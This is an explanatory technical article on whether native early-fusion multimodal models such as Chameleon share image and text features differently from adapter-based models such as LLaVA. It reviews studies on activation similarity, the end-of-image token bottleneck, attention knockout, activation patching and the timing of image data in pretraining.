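# Early-fusion and adapter-based training: how each affects the features that image and text share in a multimodal model

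## How images are added to language models, and what a shared feature is

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Nearly all current ones build on the design of large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers add images to such a model in two main ways. They can take a language model already trained on text and connect it to a vision encoder, which is a network, usually pretrained, that turns image patches into vectors. Or they can train one network on images and text together from the start.

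Models of both kinds can caption a photograph of a dog, but we can't tell from a correct caption whether the network represents the pictured dog and the written word "dog" in the same way internally, or holds two representations and converts one into the other before the output. We can compare the two kinds of model by following a picture of a dog and the word "dog" through each.

### The word

The word is simpler to handle than the image, and both models process it in much the same way. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. The vector for "dog", a few thousand numbers long, then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token has its own.

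Each layer has two main components, attention and a feed-forward network, and a network built from such layers is called a transformer. Attention moves information between tokens. For example, in "the dog barked", it can copy information about the dog into the vector for "barked". The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In text-only models, these feed-forward networks act as a kind of memory for facts, according to research reviewed in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025). After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

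### The picture in an adapter-based model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an adapter-based model. Its adapter is a small trained module that maps a vision encoder's vectors into the input space of a pretrained language model. The language model is Vicuna, and the encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions.

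The encoder converts the photograph of the dog into a grid of vectors, Z. The adapter multiplies each of them by a single trained matrix, W:

H = W · Z

The resulting vectors, H, have the same length as Vicuna's word vectors. They enter the first layer in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question, and the same attention and feed-forward networks process both.

Liu and colleagues train LLaVA in two stages. They first freeze the encoder and Vicuna and train only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that Vicuna produces the right caption. They compare this stage to training a visual tokenizer that fits the language model. Then they train W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, so LLaVA is never trained to predict any part of an image.

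That loss doesn't require W to place the dog's patches near the vector for the word "dog". A matrix that sent them to a distant part of the input space would achieve just as low a loss, provided that Vicuna's layers still produced the right words. But W receives vectors from CLIP rather than raw pixels. CLIP learned from captions, so its vectors already encode much of what people write about when they describe a picture.

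The recipe is still in use. *LLaVA-OneVision-2 (2026)* has a newer encoder, a two-layer network as its adapter and the pretrained language model Qwen3-8B.

### The picture in a native model

Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024, is a native model, meaning that its developers trained it on images and text together from the start, without a pretrained language model. It has no adapter. Instead, an image tokenizer converts a 512-by-512-pixel photograph into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a set of 8,192 discrete codes, according to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024). These codes make up one eighth of the model's 65,536-entry vocabulary, which also contains the text tokens. The model looks up a vector for an image code in the same way as it does for a word such as "dog".

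Lee, Golden and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, report that Chameleon's transformer largely follows the design of Llama 2, a text model, but that Meta trained it from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed data. Throughout training, it learned to predict the next token, whether a word or an image code. To produce an image, Chameleon generates 1,024 codes one after another, and a separate decoder turns them into a picture.

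Chameleon's first layer therefore receives a much less processed form of the dog image than Vicuna's does. Chameleon's image tokenizer is a VQ-GAN, a type that Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Narrow Gate* as capturing local visual detail rather than meaning. A code may represent a patch of brown fur or a blurred edge. If anything in Chameleon represents "dog", the transformer has to build it from image codes and words.

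### What would count as a shared feature

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the intermediate vectors it computes) that represents some property of the input. If a model has a "dog" feature, its activations extend further in that direction when the text or picture contains a dog.

Researchers need some way to find such directions. One is the linear probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations to detect a property they have chosen and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In a common form it computes

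f = ReLU(A·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here f lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total of f, and the penalty pushes most entries to zero. A researcher then names each entry, for example "dog", after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name is an interpretation. One concept may also be split over several entries, so the model may still have a shared "dog" feature even if researchers find no single entry for both pictures and words.

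A shared feature must be active for the same concept in images and text, and changing it must affect the output in the same way for both. A shared "dog" feature, for example, should activate strongly on photographs of dogs and sentences about dogs, but weakly on photographs and sentences about bicycles. If subtracting the "dog" direction from the residual stream at the image tokens stops the model from answering "dog" when asked what a picture shows, subtracting the same direction at the text tokens should similarly impair its answers about a written description of a dog.

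Neither test is enough alone. A direction can be active for both images and text while the later layers use it only at text tokens. Conversely, a model might have two separate features, one direction for dogs in images and another for dogs in text, that both raise the probability of the answer "dog".

The tests require different methods. Lin, Basu and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tools such as the linear probe, which record what a model's activations contain, from causal interventions, which alter the activations and measure the effect on the output. A common intervention is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a photograph of a cheetah, stores the activations at a chosen token, and writes them over the corresponding activations while the model processes a photograph of an eagle. If the answer changes to "cheetah", the stored activations held the animal's identity. But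 patching replaces all the information at that token, so it doesn't show which direction in the activations encodes the animal. Testing a claim about a shared feature requires an intervention on a single direction.

### Two labels with too many meanings

Writers on this subject usually sort models with the words "early fusion" and "native", and they do not agree on what either one means.

The "early" in "early fusion" can refer to training or to the network. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), Liew, Suzuki and Tokui use the term for training that includes image data from the first step, and treat "native multimodal pre-training" as a synonym. Their models still process images with a pretrained vision encoder, SigLIP2. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta, also defines early fusion by when image data enters training, and also uses a frozen SigLIP2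 encoder by default. The survey *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025) applies the term to the network, covering any design that merges image features with text before the language model's first layer, including LLaVA. *Multi-modal Generative AI* (2024) limits it to models with an image tokenizer and no pretrained vision model, which excludes LLaVA. *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures* (2024) has a "tokenized early fusion" category, in which models may start from a pretrained language model.

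The term "native" is also used inconsistently. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) apply it to models that learn from all modalities at once, without a pretrained language model or encoder. They train both early-fusion models, which feed raw image patches through one linear layer into a single transformer, and late-fusion models, which first pass images through a vision encoder that starts from random weights. Serra and colleagues reserve "native" for models trained from scratch that also generate images and use no text-aligned encoder such as CLIP. By that definition, none of the 457 models in the study by Shukor and colleagues is native, because they generate text but not images.

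Other papers differ more in how they use "native". *NaViL (2025)* counts a model as native even if it starts from a pretrained language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling (2026)* excludes all late-fusion models, so the "native late-fusion model" of Shukor and colleagues would not count as native under its definition.

"Early fusion" is best used only to mean that image and text tokens pass through one transformer from its first layer. That describes LLaVA's language model as well as Chameleon, so the term is not very informative unless one also states whether the transformer was trained from scratch. "Native" can keep the meaning it had for Chameleon above, and "late introduction" can mean text-only pretraining followed by joint training on images and text. Even with these narrower definitions, two models with the same label may differ in ways that matter for shared features.

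### Four design choices

It is safer to ask four separate questions about a model.

Images can be introduced earlier or later in training. Liew and colleagues train a model on some amount of text alone, then switch to a mixture of text and images. They use "early fusion" to mean training with no text-only stage. They also show why the effect of timing is hard to isolate. With a fixed amount of data, a model that starts on images later must then train on a mixture with a higher proportion of images.

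*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compares four ways to encode images: vectors from a frozen SigLIP-2 encoder, raw pixel patches, discrete codes, and a split scheme with one encoding for reading images and another for generating them. This choice affects how to interpret the first test of a shared feature. A text-aligned encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP produces vectors in which "dog" is already easy to detect, so any match with the word "dog" may come more from the encoder's training than from the transformer's.

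A model that generates images by predicting image codes has to predict details that a caption can omit, such as the angle of a dog's ears. Serra and colleagues suspect that this requirement makes a model more likely to keep separate internal pathways for images and text. They suspect that the model's training history and type of image encoder also contribute.

Image and text tokens use the same weights in LLaVA's language model and in Chameleon. *MoMa*, which Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues built on Chameleon's design, has shared attention but separate groups of feed-forward networks for image tokens and text tokens. Shukor and colleagues compared a fixed division of this kind with a learned one, in which the model itself assigns tokens to feed-forward networks. Separate weights remove one reason to expect shared features but don't rule them out, because both groups add their outputs to a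 residual stream that the same attention layers then take as input.

The table gives the answers to the four questions for some of these models. Serra and colleagues compare Chameleon with Janus and VILA-U, two models that generate images and started from a pretrained language model.

| Model | When images enter | Encoding of input images | Generates images | Same transformer weights for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
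| LLaVA | After text-only pretraining | Vectors from CLIP | No | Yes |
| Chameleon | From the start | Discrete codes | Yes | Yes |
| *MoMa* | From the start | Discrete codes | Yes | Attention only |
| Janus | After text-only pretraining | Vectors from SigLIP | Yes | Yes |
| VILA-U | After text-only pretraining | Discrete codes built on text-aligned features | Yes | Yes |
| Early fusion in Shukor and colleagues | From the start | Raw patches | No | Yes, in the dense version |
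| Late fusion in Shukor and colleagues | From the start | Vectors from an encoder trained from scratch | No | Yes, after the encoder |

LLaVA and Chameleon, the usual representatives of the two routes, differ on three of the four questions and in the amount and kind of their training data. If one had more shared features than the other, we could not tell which difference was responsible. Most comparisons of published models have this weakness. Liew and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier work on scaling, which mainly compared models with a pretrained encoder to models without one. Their own experiments keep the encoder and vary the timing, but they measure loss and benchmark performance, not the features inside the model. No study found so far isolates the order of training and then tests for shared features.

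### The question and three views

Does training a model on images and text together, rather than on text first and images later, change how much it uses the same features for a concept in pictures and in writing?

One view is that joint training from scratch keeps images and text apart. Serra and colleagues interpret their results this way, having found that image and text tokens occupy separate regions of activation space in two native multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3. A second view, which draws on *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, is that early joint training ties images and text together, because a model that receives images late relies on what it learned from text. A third view is that a text-trained model already has most of the features that images need, so an adapter only has to connect the images to them. This would explain why pretrained vision and language networks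 often need surprisingly little adaptation to work together, as Shukor and colleagues remark.

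## The view that joint training from scratch keeps image and text apart

An adapter-based model's language model has already learned from text how to represent thousands of concepts before it receives any images. Its later layers can use images only if they fit those representations. A model that starts from random weights has no existing representations to match, so it can keep images in one region of its activation space and text in another, as long as attention can carry information between the two.

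Serra and colleagues offer this explanation for the separation they measured in native models. Their study first appeared in December 2024, and they published a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The study is the most direct comparison of the two routes found so far, but the finished models it compares differ in much more than the order of their training.

### The models

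The native models are Chameleon, in versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, and Emu3, which has 8 billion. Both receive images as codes from a VQ-GAN tokenizer and learn to predict these codes as well as words. The other four models started from pretrained language models. LLaVA and Pixtral produce only text, while Janus and VILA-U also generate images. The study uses LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later model than the original LLaVA, with Qwen2-7B as its language model and SigLIP as its encoder.

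Emu3's developers had released one version for generating images and another for understanding them. Serra and colleagues wanted a single model that did both, as Chameleon does, so they fine-tuned the image-generating version on 150,000 examples of instructions about images and 37,500 examples from the training sets of VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and MS-COCO (photographs with captions). They then tested it on other examples from VQAv2 and MS-COCO. Emu3's route from image to text may therefore result partly from this fine-tuning, so Chameleon provides clearer evidence about the effects of joint training from scratch.

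### How far apart images and text lie

The simplest measure of separation is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chameleon-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors in a space that large are almost always close to a right angle. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore high.

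Serra and colleagues ran 10,000 photographs and their captions from the Flickr30k dataset through each model and recorded the residual stream at image tokens and text tokens. They then calculated the median similarity between the two at each layer. It stayed below 0.10 in every layer of both sizes of Chameleon. Emu3 and LLaVA both started at about 0.2, but Emu3 fell to 0 in its last layers while LLaVA rose to 0.5. Similarity also rose with depth in Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U.

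These medians describe image and text tokens in general, so they don't show whether a dog photograph is more similar to its own caption than to one about a bicycle. Some of LLaVA's rise could come from a component that all its tokens share in late layers, regardless of their content.

The second measure takes the length of the vectors into account. The researchers grouped the activations with a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where points are densely packed, and merges neighbouring regions if a statistical test can't tell them apart. The algorithm has no information about which points come from images. Afterwards, they calculated how well the clusters matched the two modalities, using a homogeneity score:

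h = 1 − H(M | C) / H(M)

H(M) is the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen token is image or text, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its cluster. A score of 1 means every cluster contains only one modality. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 at every layer. LLaVA started at almost 1 and fell to about 0.6 in its later layers. Knowing a token's cluster there still removes about 60% of the uncertainty about its modality, so images and text mix only partly.

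As LLaVA's early layers show, adapter-based models also begin with a large gap between image and text. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined tokens as they enter the language model. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between image and text tokens, and a linear probe distinguished the two perfectly. The vectors also differ in length. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) measured image vectors before and after the adapter and found that some adapters shrink them considerably, but that a substantial difference from text remains in every model it analysed. The adapter therefore doesn't close the gap. The language model's layers narrow it in LLaVA and the other three adapted models, but not in Chameleon.

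Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence in *Mixture-of-Transformers* that a model of Chameleon's type keeps its modalities apart. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text, images and speech, using Chameleon's method of turning everything into discrete tokens. They examined its activations with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Text, images and speech occupied distinct regions at all four layers they show, from the first to the 32nd. They had no adapter-based model for comparison, so their result doesn't show whether introducing the other modalities after text would have produced more mixing.

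*Mind the Gap No More* (2026), by contrast, argues that the gap is inherent in models that join a separate encoder to a language model, and that native models with one vocabulary for all modalities avoid it. The argument rests on native models looking up the vectors for image codes and words in the same table. But a shared table doesn't force the vectors for image codes to lie near those for words. Chameleon has such a table, and its image and text vectors are nearly at right angles from the first layers to the last.

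A newer native model gives a more serious reason for caution. *Gestalt* (2026) uses detailed image captions to compare token representations at layer 24 in several models, including Qwen3.8-9B-Distill, which the paper describes as trained from scratch on images and text together. In this model, the modalities partly overlap, although many text tokens remain separate from the images. If that description of its training is right, training from scratch doesn't always lead to complete separation. Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions cover only some designs. They tested no native model that encodes images as continuous, higher-level vectors, and none with a diffusion-based image decoder.

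Two sets of activations can also be far apart and still share features, because a "dog" direction could be present in both regions. An experiment on Chameleon gives a hint that its image and text regions aren't isolated from each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, calculated the direction from Chameleon's average image code to its average text token, and removed it from the activations while the model worked on problems without images. Accuracy at following navigation instructions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose slightly. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered its navigation accuracy by only 2 points.

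### Competition for the same weights

Serra and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the separation: what a model has learned before it sees images, whether it generates images, and the type of image encoder it uses. Janus and VILA-U only partly control for the last two. The researchers did not train matched models from scratch and from a pretrained language model, so the link between training history and separation is an inference from six models.

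Developers have seen other signs that images and text make conflicting demands on a shared transformer. *QLIP* (2025), which introduces an image tokenizer and a unified model built on it, credits the Chameleon team with reporting "norm growth due to competition from multiple modalities". The norm of an activation is its length as a vector. It matters because attention compares tokens by multiplying two vectors, a query q from the token that receives information and a key k from the token that supplies it:

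score = (q · k) / √d

where d is the length of the key as a list of numbers. A softmax function then converts a token's scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Longer queries and keys produce more extreme scores, so the tokens with the highest scores take nearly all the weight. When images and text pass through the same weights, each can gain influence over the result by producing larger activations, and the other can regain it by growing in turn. That is a plausible reading of "competition" here, and it would explain why norms keep rising during training.

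In Chameleon the problem was severe enough to stop training from working. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, the model diverged after about 20% of training unless its developers added QK-Norm, which normalizes the queries and keys before attention multiplies them. They also needed a penalty on the model's final scores, called logits. The probability of vocabulary entry i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(z(j))

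If every logit z increases by the same amount c, the numerator and Z are both multiplied by exp(c), and the probabilities stay the same. The ordinary training loss therefore does nothing to stop the logits from drifting upwards together, so training adds a penalty of 10⁻⁵ · (log Z)² to prevent this drift.

This instability is weak evidence for separate features. It fits the idea that images and text place conflicting demands on the model, but it concerns the size of activations, which cosine similarity ignores. It is also unclear whether training from scratch causes the instability. The unified model in *QLIP* starts from Llama 3, a pretrained text model, and *QLIP* still adds QK-Norm to control norm growth. It also uses separate softmax functions for text and image tokens at the output, so that words compete for probability only with other words.

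Experiments with separate weights support this view somewhat better. Liang and colleagues gave each modality its own feed-forward networks, attention matrices and normalization, but kept attention across the whole sequence. On Chameleon's task, their 7-billion-parameter model matched one that shared all its weights between modalities, using 55.8% of the training computation. Shukor and colleagues found that native models with several feed-forward networks to choose from learn to specialize some of them by modality. Evidently, images and text still need different processing when a model is trained from scratch. As with *MoMa*, though, separate weights don't rule out shared features.

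### The end-of-image token

Chameleon can describe photographs, so information must pass from its image tokens to its text tokens even though they occupy separate regions. Only attention can move that information, so Serra and colleagues measured which tokens in the image part of the prompt the text tokens attend to. They used 10,000 prompts, each an animal photograph from the ImageNet dataset followed by the words "This animal is a".

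In Chameleon-7B, 40% to 50% of this attention goes to the end-of-image token between layers 2 and 6. This single token marks where the image stops and the text begins. Its share stays above 15 to 20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, the same token receives more than 30 to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it receives 10 to 20% up to layer 13 and less than 10% after that, and the rest is spread over the image tokens.

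A token can attract attention without containing anything useful, so the researchers also tested what each token encodes. For each photograph, they took the activation at a given token and found the 30 other photographs with the most similar activations at that token. The score, called neighbourhood overlap, is the fraction of those 30 that show the same kind of animal as the original. With 100 kinds of animal in equal numbers, chance is about 0.01.

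The end-of-image token scores above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3. Chameleon's last image token receives between 66% and 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers but scores close to zero. The ordinary image tokens in Chameleon and Emu3 encode the animal in early layers and gradually stop encoding it after layer 10. In LLaVA, by contrast, the image tokens stay above 0.4, while the end-of-image token drops from about 0.2 to below 0.1.

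The results were similar when the researchers replaced the animal labels with MS-COCO captions and compared the captions using a separate text encoder. Photographs with similar captions tend to produce similar activations at Chameleon's end-of-image token. This doesn't establish that the token shares features with Chameleon's own text tokens, because two spaces can group the same items in similar ways while using entirely different directions.

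The position of the end-of-image token suggests a reason for its role. Chameleon processes a sequence from left to right, so at each token it can use only that token and earlier ones. At the last image token, it can use the whole picture but only has to predict the end-of-image token, which follows every image. The end-of-image token is the first at which the model has to predict what comes after the picture. At earlier image tokens, the late layers have to prepare the next image code, for which a brown patch of fur may matter more than the word "dog". This is an inference from how the model trains, and it can't be the full explanation, since Janus and VILA-U also learn to generate images and do not rely on the end-of-image token.

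### Blocking the token

High attention and useful content make the end-of-image token a likely channel, but they don't prove that the answer depends on it. To test this, Serra and colleagues used attention knockout. They set the attention weights from the text tokens to a chosen token to zero, which stops information from passing directly from that token to the text, and measured how much performance fell.

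They blocked attention in two ways. The first stops the text from attending to the end-of-image token but leaves the image tokens available. The second stops the text from attending to any of the image tokens but leaves the end-of-image token available, and that token can still attend to the image and pass on information from it. The table gives the results on 2,000 examples from each dataset. VQAv2 scores measure agreement with people's answers, MS-COCO and Flickr30k scores measure how closely the model's captions match human ones, and the ImageNet column shows neighbourhood overlap at the output.

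| Model | Text tokens cut off from | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | All image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | All image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
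| LLaVA | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | All image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Chameleon-7B almost completely loses its ability to caption photographs when its text tokens can't attend to the end-of-image token, even though all 1,024 image tokens remain available. On ImageNet, blocking those 1,024 tokens makes no difference. The 34-billion-parameter version is similarly dependent on the end-of-image token, and its MS-COCO score falls from 0.47 to 0.01 without it. LLaVA hardly changes without that token but fails without the image tokens. In Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, blocking the end-of-image token changes no score by more than 0.03, while blocking the image tokens reduces captioning scores to 0.02 or less.

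The researchers call this single-token channel a "narrow gate", but the name fits Emu3 less well. When the text can't read the end-of-image token, Emu3's performance falls by roughly half on the two captioning datasets, but by about 31% on ImageNet and only 16% on VQAv2. The researchers describe the drop as roughly half across tasks. On VQAv2, Emu3 scores lower when the text can't read the image tokens (0.42) than when it can't read the end-of-image token (0.48). Questions about a small detail may require information that a summary of the whole image omits. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 examples could also have taught Emu3 to get answers from individual image tokens.

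A smaller exception appears in Chameleon-7B, where blocking only the last image token reduces the MS-COCO score from 0.48 to 0.32 and the Flickr30k score from 0.34 to 0.20. These drops are large, although the researchers state that no special token apart from the end-of-image token plays a significant role. The last image token must contribute something to captions, even though it encodes little about which kind of animal an ImageNet photograph shows. Blocking it has almost no effect in the larger Chameleon.

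### Replacing the token

Knockout shows that Chameleon needs the end-of-image token. Activation patching tests whether changing that token's contents is enough to change the model's answer. Serra and colleagues paired 20 kinds of animal, such as bee-eaters with cheetahs, and used 100 photographs of each kind. They patched the end-of-image activation from a cheetah photograph into the model's run on a bee-eater photograph, one layer at a time, and had the model complete "This animal is a".

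The replacement counts as successful if the model then gives "cheetah" a higher probability than "bee-eater". It succeeded in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, and had no measurable effect in LLaVA. To find out whether the rest of the prediction changed as well, the researchers compared the full set of word probabilities with those for the cheetah photograph:

similarity = Σ min(q(i), p(i))

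Here q(i) is the probability of word i after the replacement and p(i) is its probability for the cheetah photograph. The sum is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The sum rose sharply when the replacement took place about 30% of the way through the network or later, and peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. Replacing a single vector can therefore make Chameleon's word probabilities for a photograph of one animal close to those for the other, even though the image tokens still come from the original photograph.

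LLaVA's lack of response is expected from the knockout results, since it keeps the animal's identity in its image tokens, and isn't evidence that LLaVA is harder to influence in general. Because patching replaces the whole activation, it can't show whether Chameleon's end-of-image token encodes "cheetah" along the same direction as the written word or along a different one that later layers translate.

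All these interventions concern information that travels from images to text. Serra and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and we don't yet know from their study whether a written description guides image generation through a similarly narrow channel. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports a related problem, finding that unified models can memorize something during training and express it in images but not in text. Keeping images and text apart would naturally lead to this, but the finding is about unified models in general and doesn't isolate the effect of training from scratch.

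### Spreading the flow over other tokens

The dependence on one token is easy to remove. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples of instructions and questions about images, hiding the end-of-image token from the text throughout. One pass through this data takes about 117 updates at 128 examples per step. Performance with the token blocked rose steadily on MS-COCO and VQAv2 and approached the level of the intact model. Models fine-tuned on the same data without hiding the token still depended on it.

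The second result shows that ordinary fine-tuning on questions about images doesn't by itself remove the narrow gate, so the researchers' earlier preparation of Emu3 probably didn't hide a much stronger one. The preparation could still have helped create the gate, and no test of the original image-generating version rules this out.

The speed of the change also affects how we should interpret the separation. Chameleon's original training took years of computing time, but a short period of fine-tuning was enough for its text tokens to receive from the image tokens the information they had previously received from one summary.

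The image tokens must have contained usable information about the picture before this fine-tuning. The researchers report task scores after it, but not cosine similarity or homogeneity, so the image and text regions may have moved closer together, or the model may have learned to use the image tokens when processing text while the gap stayed the same.

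## The view that early joint training ties image and text together

Serra and colleagues suggest that what a language model has learned from text brings image features closer to text features. On a second view, the same knowledge is an obstacle. A model that has trained on hundreds of billions of words before its first picture can often predict the next word of a caption from the words before it, so learning from the picture may improve its predictions only slightly. If images are present from the start, on this view, each modality influences how the network represents the other.

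The fullest case for this view is *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, which Meta published in August 2026. The researchers argue that introducing visual data late leaves visual signals "forced to conform to a pre-existing language space", while joint training lets both representations develop together. But most of their evidence is about model performance, which can improve without image and text sharing more features.

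### One design, with images added at different times

Most of the study's experiments use the same 2.3-billion-parameter network, which resembles Llama 3. In each of its 16 layers, image and text tokens share attention but have separate feed-forward networks. A frozen SigLIP-2 encoder turns each picture into 256 vectors. The model learns to predict text one token at a time and to generate images by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. To generate an image, the network turns random noise into the encoder's vectors for a picture, and a separate decoder turns those vectors into pixels. The text comes from DCLM, a collection of web pages, and the images are about 350 million captioned pictures from Shutterstock.

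Native runs include images from the first step, while late-introduction runs begin with text alone. Both use the same encoder and network, which avoids the biggest problem with comparing Chameleon and LLaVA. But in both, the model receives SigLIP-2's text-aligned vectors, so it doesn't have to learn from raw pixels what a dog looks like.

To measure visual understanding, the researchers fine-tune each model for one pass through Cambrian-7M, a dataset of instructions about images, and average its scores on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general perception, knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects. The researchers use the same random seed for all runs, so we have no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance.

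In the timing experiment, every model was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion were text only. The rest were half text and half image data, split equally between captioning and generation. The later images were introduced, the worse the models did on general visual questions, text and chart reading, vision-centric tasks and every measure of image generation. A longer text-only phase improved text scores, but they barely rose between 600 and 800 billion text-only tokens.

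A later start also meant less image data. The model given images from the start trained on about 500 billion tokens of image data, while the one given images only after 800 billion tokens trained on about 100 billion. The decline could therefore come from the delay, the smaller amount of image data, or both.

Another experiment in the study, designed to find the best mixture of data, also serves as a control. The researchers trained models jointly from the start on 1 trillion tokens with different proportions of text, captioning and generation. One model received 90% text, 5% captioning and 5% generation. The model that was trained on images only after 800 billion tokens received the same totals, but with all its image data in the last fifth of training.

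The 90% text model scored 35.8 on visual understanding, compared with 37.0 for the model that had half image data throughout. Scores fell from 47.2 to 43.7 on general questions and from 25.4 to 21.4 on text and charts, even though the model was trained on images from the first step. Some of the decline in the timing experiment must therefore come from the amount of image data. Vision-centric scores rose from 44.6 to 46.3, so their decline in the timing experiment looks more like an effect of the delay. The researchers don't compare this run with their late-start models, though that would be the cleanest test of timing in the study.

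### Training in separate stages

The study also compares joint training with strict sequences, this time using the same amount of each kind of data in both. The researchers divided 1 trillion tokens into 50% text, 25% captioning and 25% generation, and trained on one kind after another in all six possible orders. No order matched joint training on visual tasks, not even the orders that put images before text, as human development does. Mixing in 12.5% of data from earlier stages helped slightly but left a large gap.

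Supporters of this view take the result as a sign that the modalities have to develop together. But forgetting could explain much of the result even if the modalities don't interact in this way. If a network learns about images and then trains on 500 billion tokens of text alone, nothing in that training preserves what it learned about images. The late-start models in the timing experiment faced a milder change, because they continued to receive text after images were added.

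Even when training is joint, the influence runs mainly from text to images. With image data fixed at 50 billion tokens, adding up to 200 billion tokens of text improved every group of visual scores and reduced the error in generating images without a caption. Some of this improvement may come from longer training. Adding captioning data to a fixed amount of text made text scores slightly worse, and adding image generation had no consistent effect on them. These results show a less equal exchange than the researchers' term "co-evolve" suggests.

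### The 13.5-billion-parameter test

The researchers repeated the timing comparison with a larger model trained on 2 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward networks and uses only a few for each token. It uses 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion parameters at a time. The table shows three of the runs. GenEval tests whether generated images match their prompts.

| Run | Text / captioning / generation | Images enter | Text accuracy | Visual understanding | Text and charts | GenEval |
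|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 70% / 25% / 5% | At the start | 54.31 | 43.08 | 27.23 | 0.482 |
| Balanced | 50% / 25% / 25% | At the start | 52.86 | 41.42 | 25.15 | 0.467 |
| Late | 50% / 25% / 25% | After 60% of training | 51.78 | 40.66 | 26.22 | 0.471 |

The full recipe beats the late run by 2.42 points on visual understanding, but it also uses a different mixture of data. The balanced run isolates timing better, and it beats the late run by only 0.76 points. The late run is slightly better at reading text and charts and on GenEval. In the smaller mixture experiment, average visual scores went from 36.1 to 35.0 and then to 36.8 as the share of text rose from 20% to 30% and then 40%, so differences of about a point can appear without a clear trend. Larger models may vary less, but with one run of each kind we can't tell whether the 0.76-point difference is a real effect.

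It is also unclear how well the two runs match. The researchers state that the late run received the same amount of image data, packed more densely into the last 40% of training. But that amount is half of 2 trillion tokens, or 1 trillion, and the last 40% has room for only 800 billion. Either the late run had less image data or the researchers counted it differently. If its last phase contained almost no text, that could also explain why it scored lower on text than the balanced run, even though a longer text-only phase had improved text scores in the smaller timing experiment.

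### Other studies of timing

Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, found a different best time to introduce images when training a vision-language model (VLM). They took versions of DCLM-1B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, saved at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its training on 4.3 trillion tokens of text. They attached a frozen SigLIP encoder to each version through a two-layer adapter and trained each on another 28 billion tokens, 10% of which were image captions. After fine-tuning on visual instructions, vision scores rose with the length of the text-only phase up to 80%, then fell at 100%. On average over six tasks, the model given images at 80% did 2% better than the one given images after its text training was complete.

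That gain fits the idea that a finished language model is harder to adapt, but the learning rate could also explain it. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the weights, and it falls almost to zero by the end of training. The versions from 20% to 80% continued along the original schedule, but Keh and colleagues had to raise the rate again for the finished model, and they acknowledge that this could have affected its score. The improvement up to 80% doesn't show the effect of timing alone either. All versions received the same amount of image data, about 2.8 billion tokens, but the later ones had also trained on far more text.

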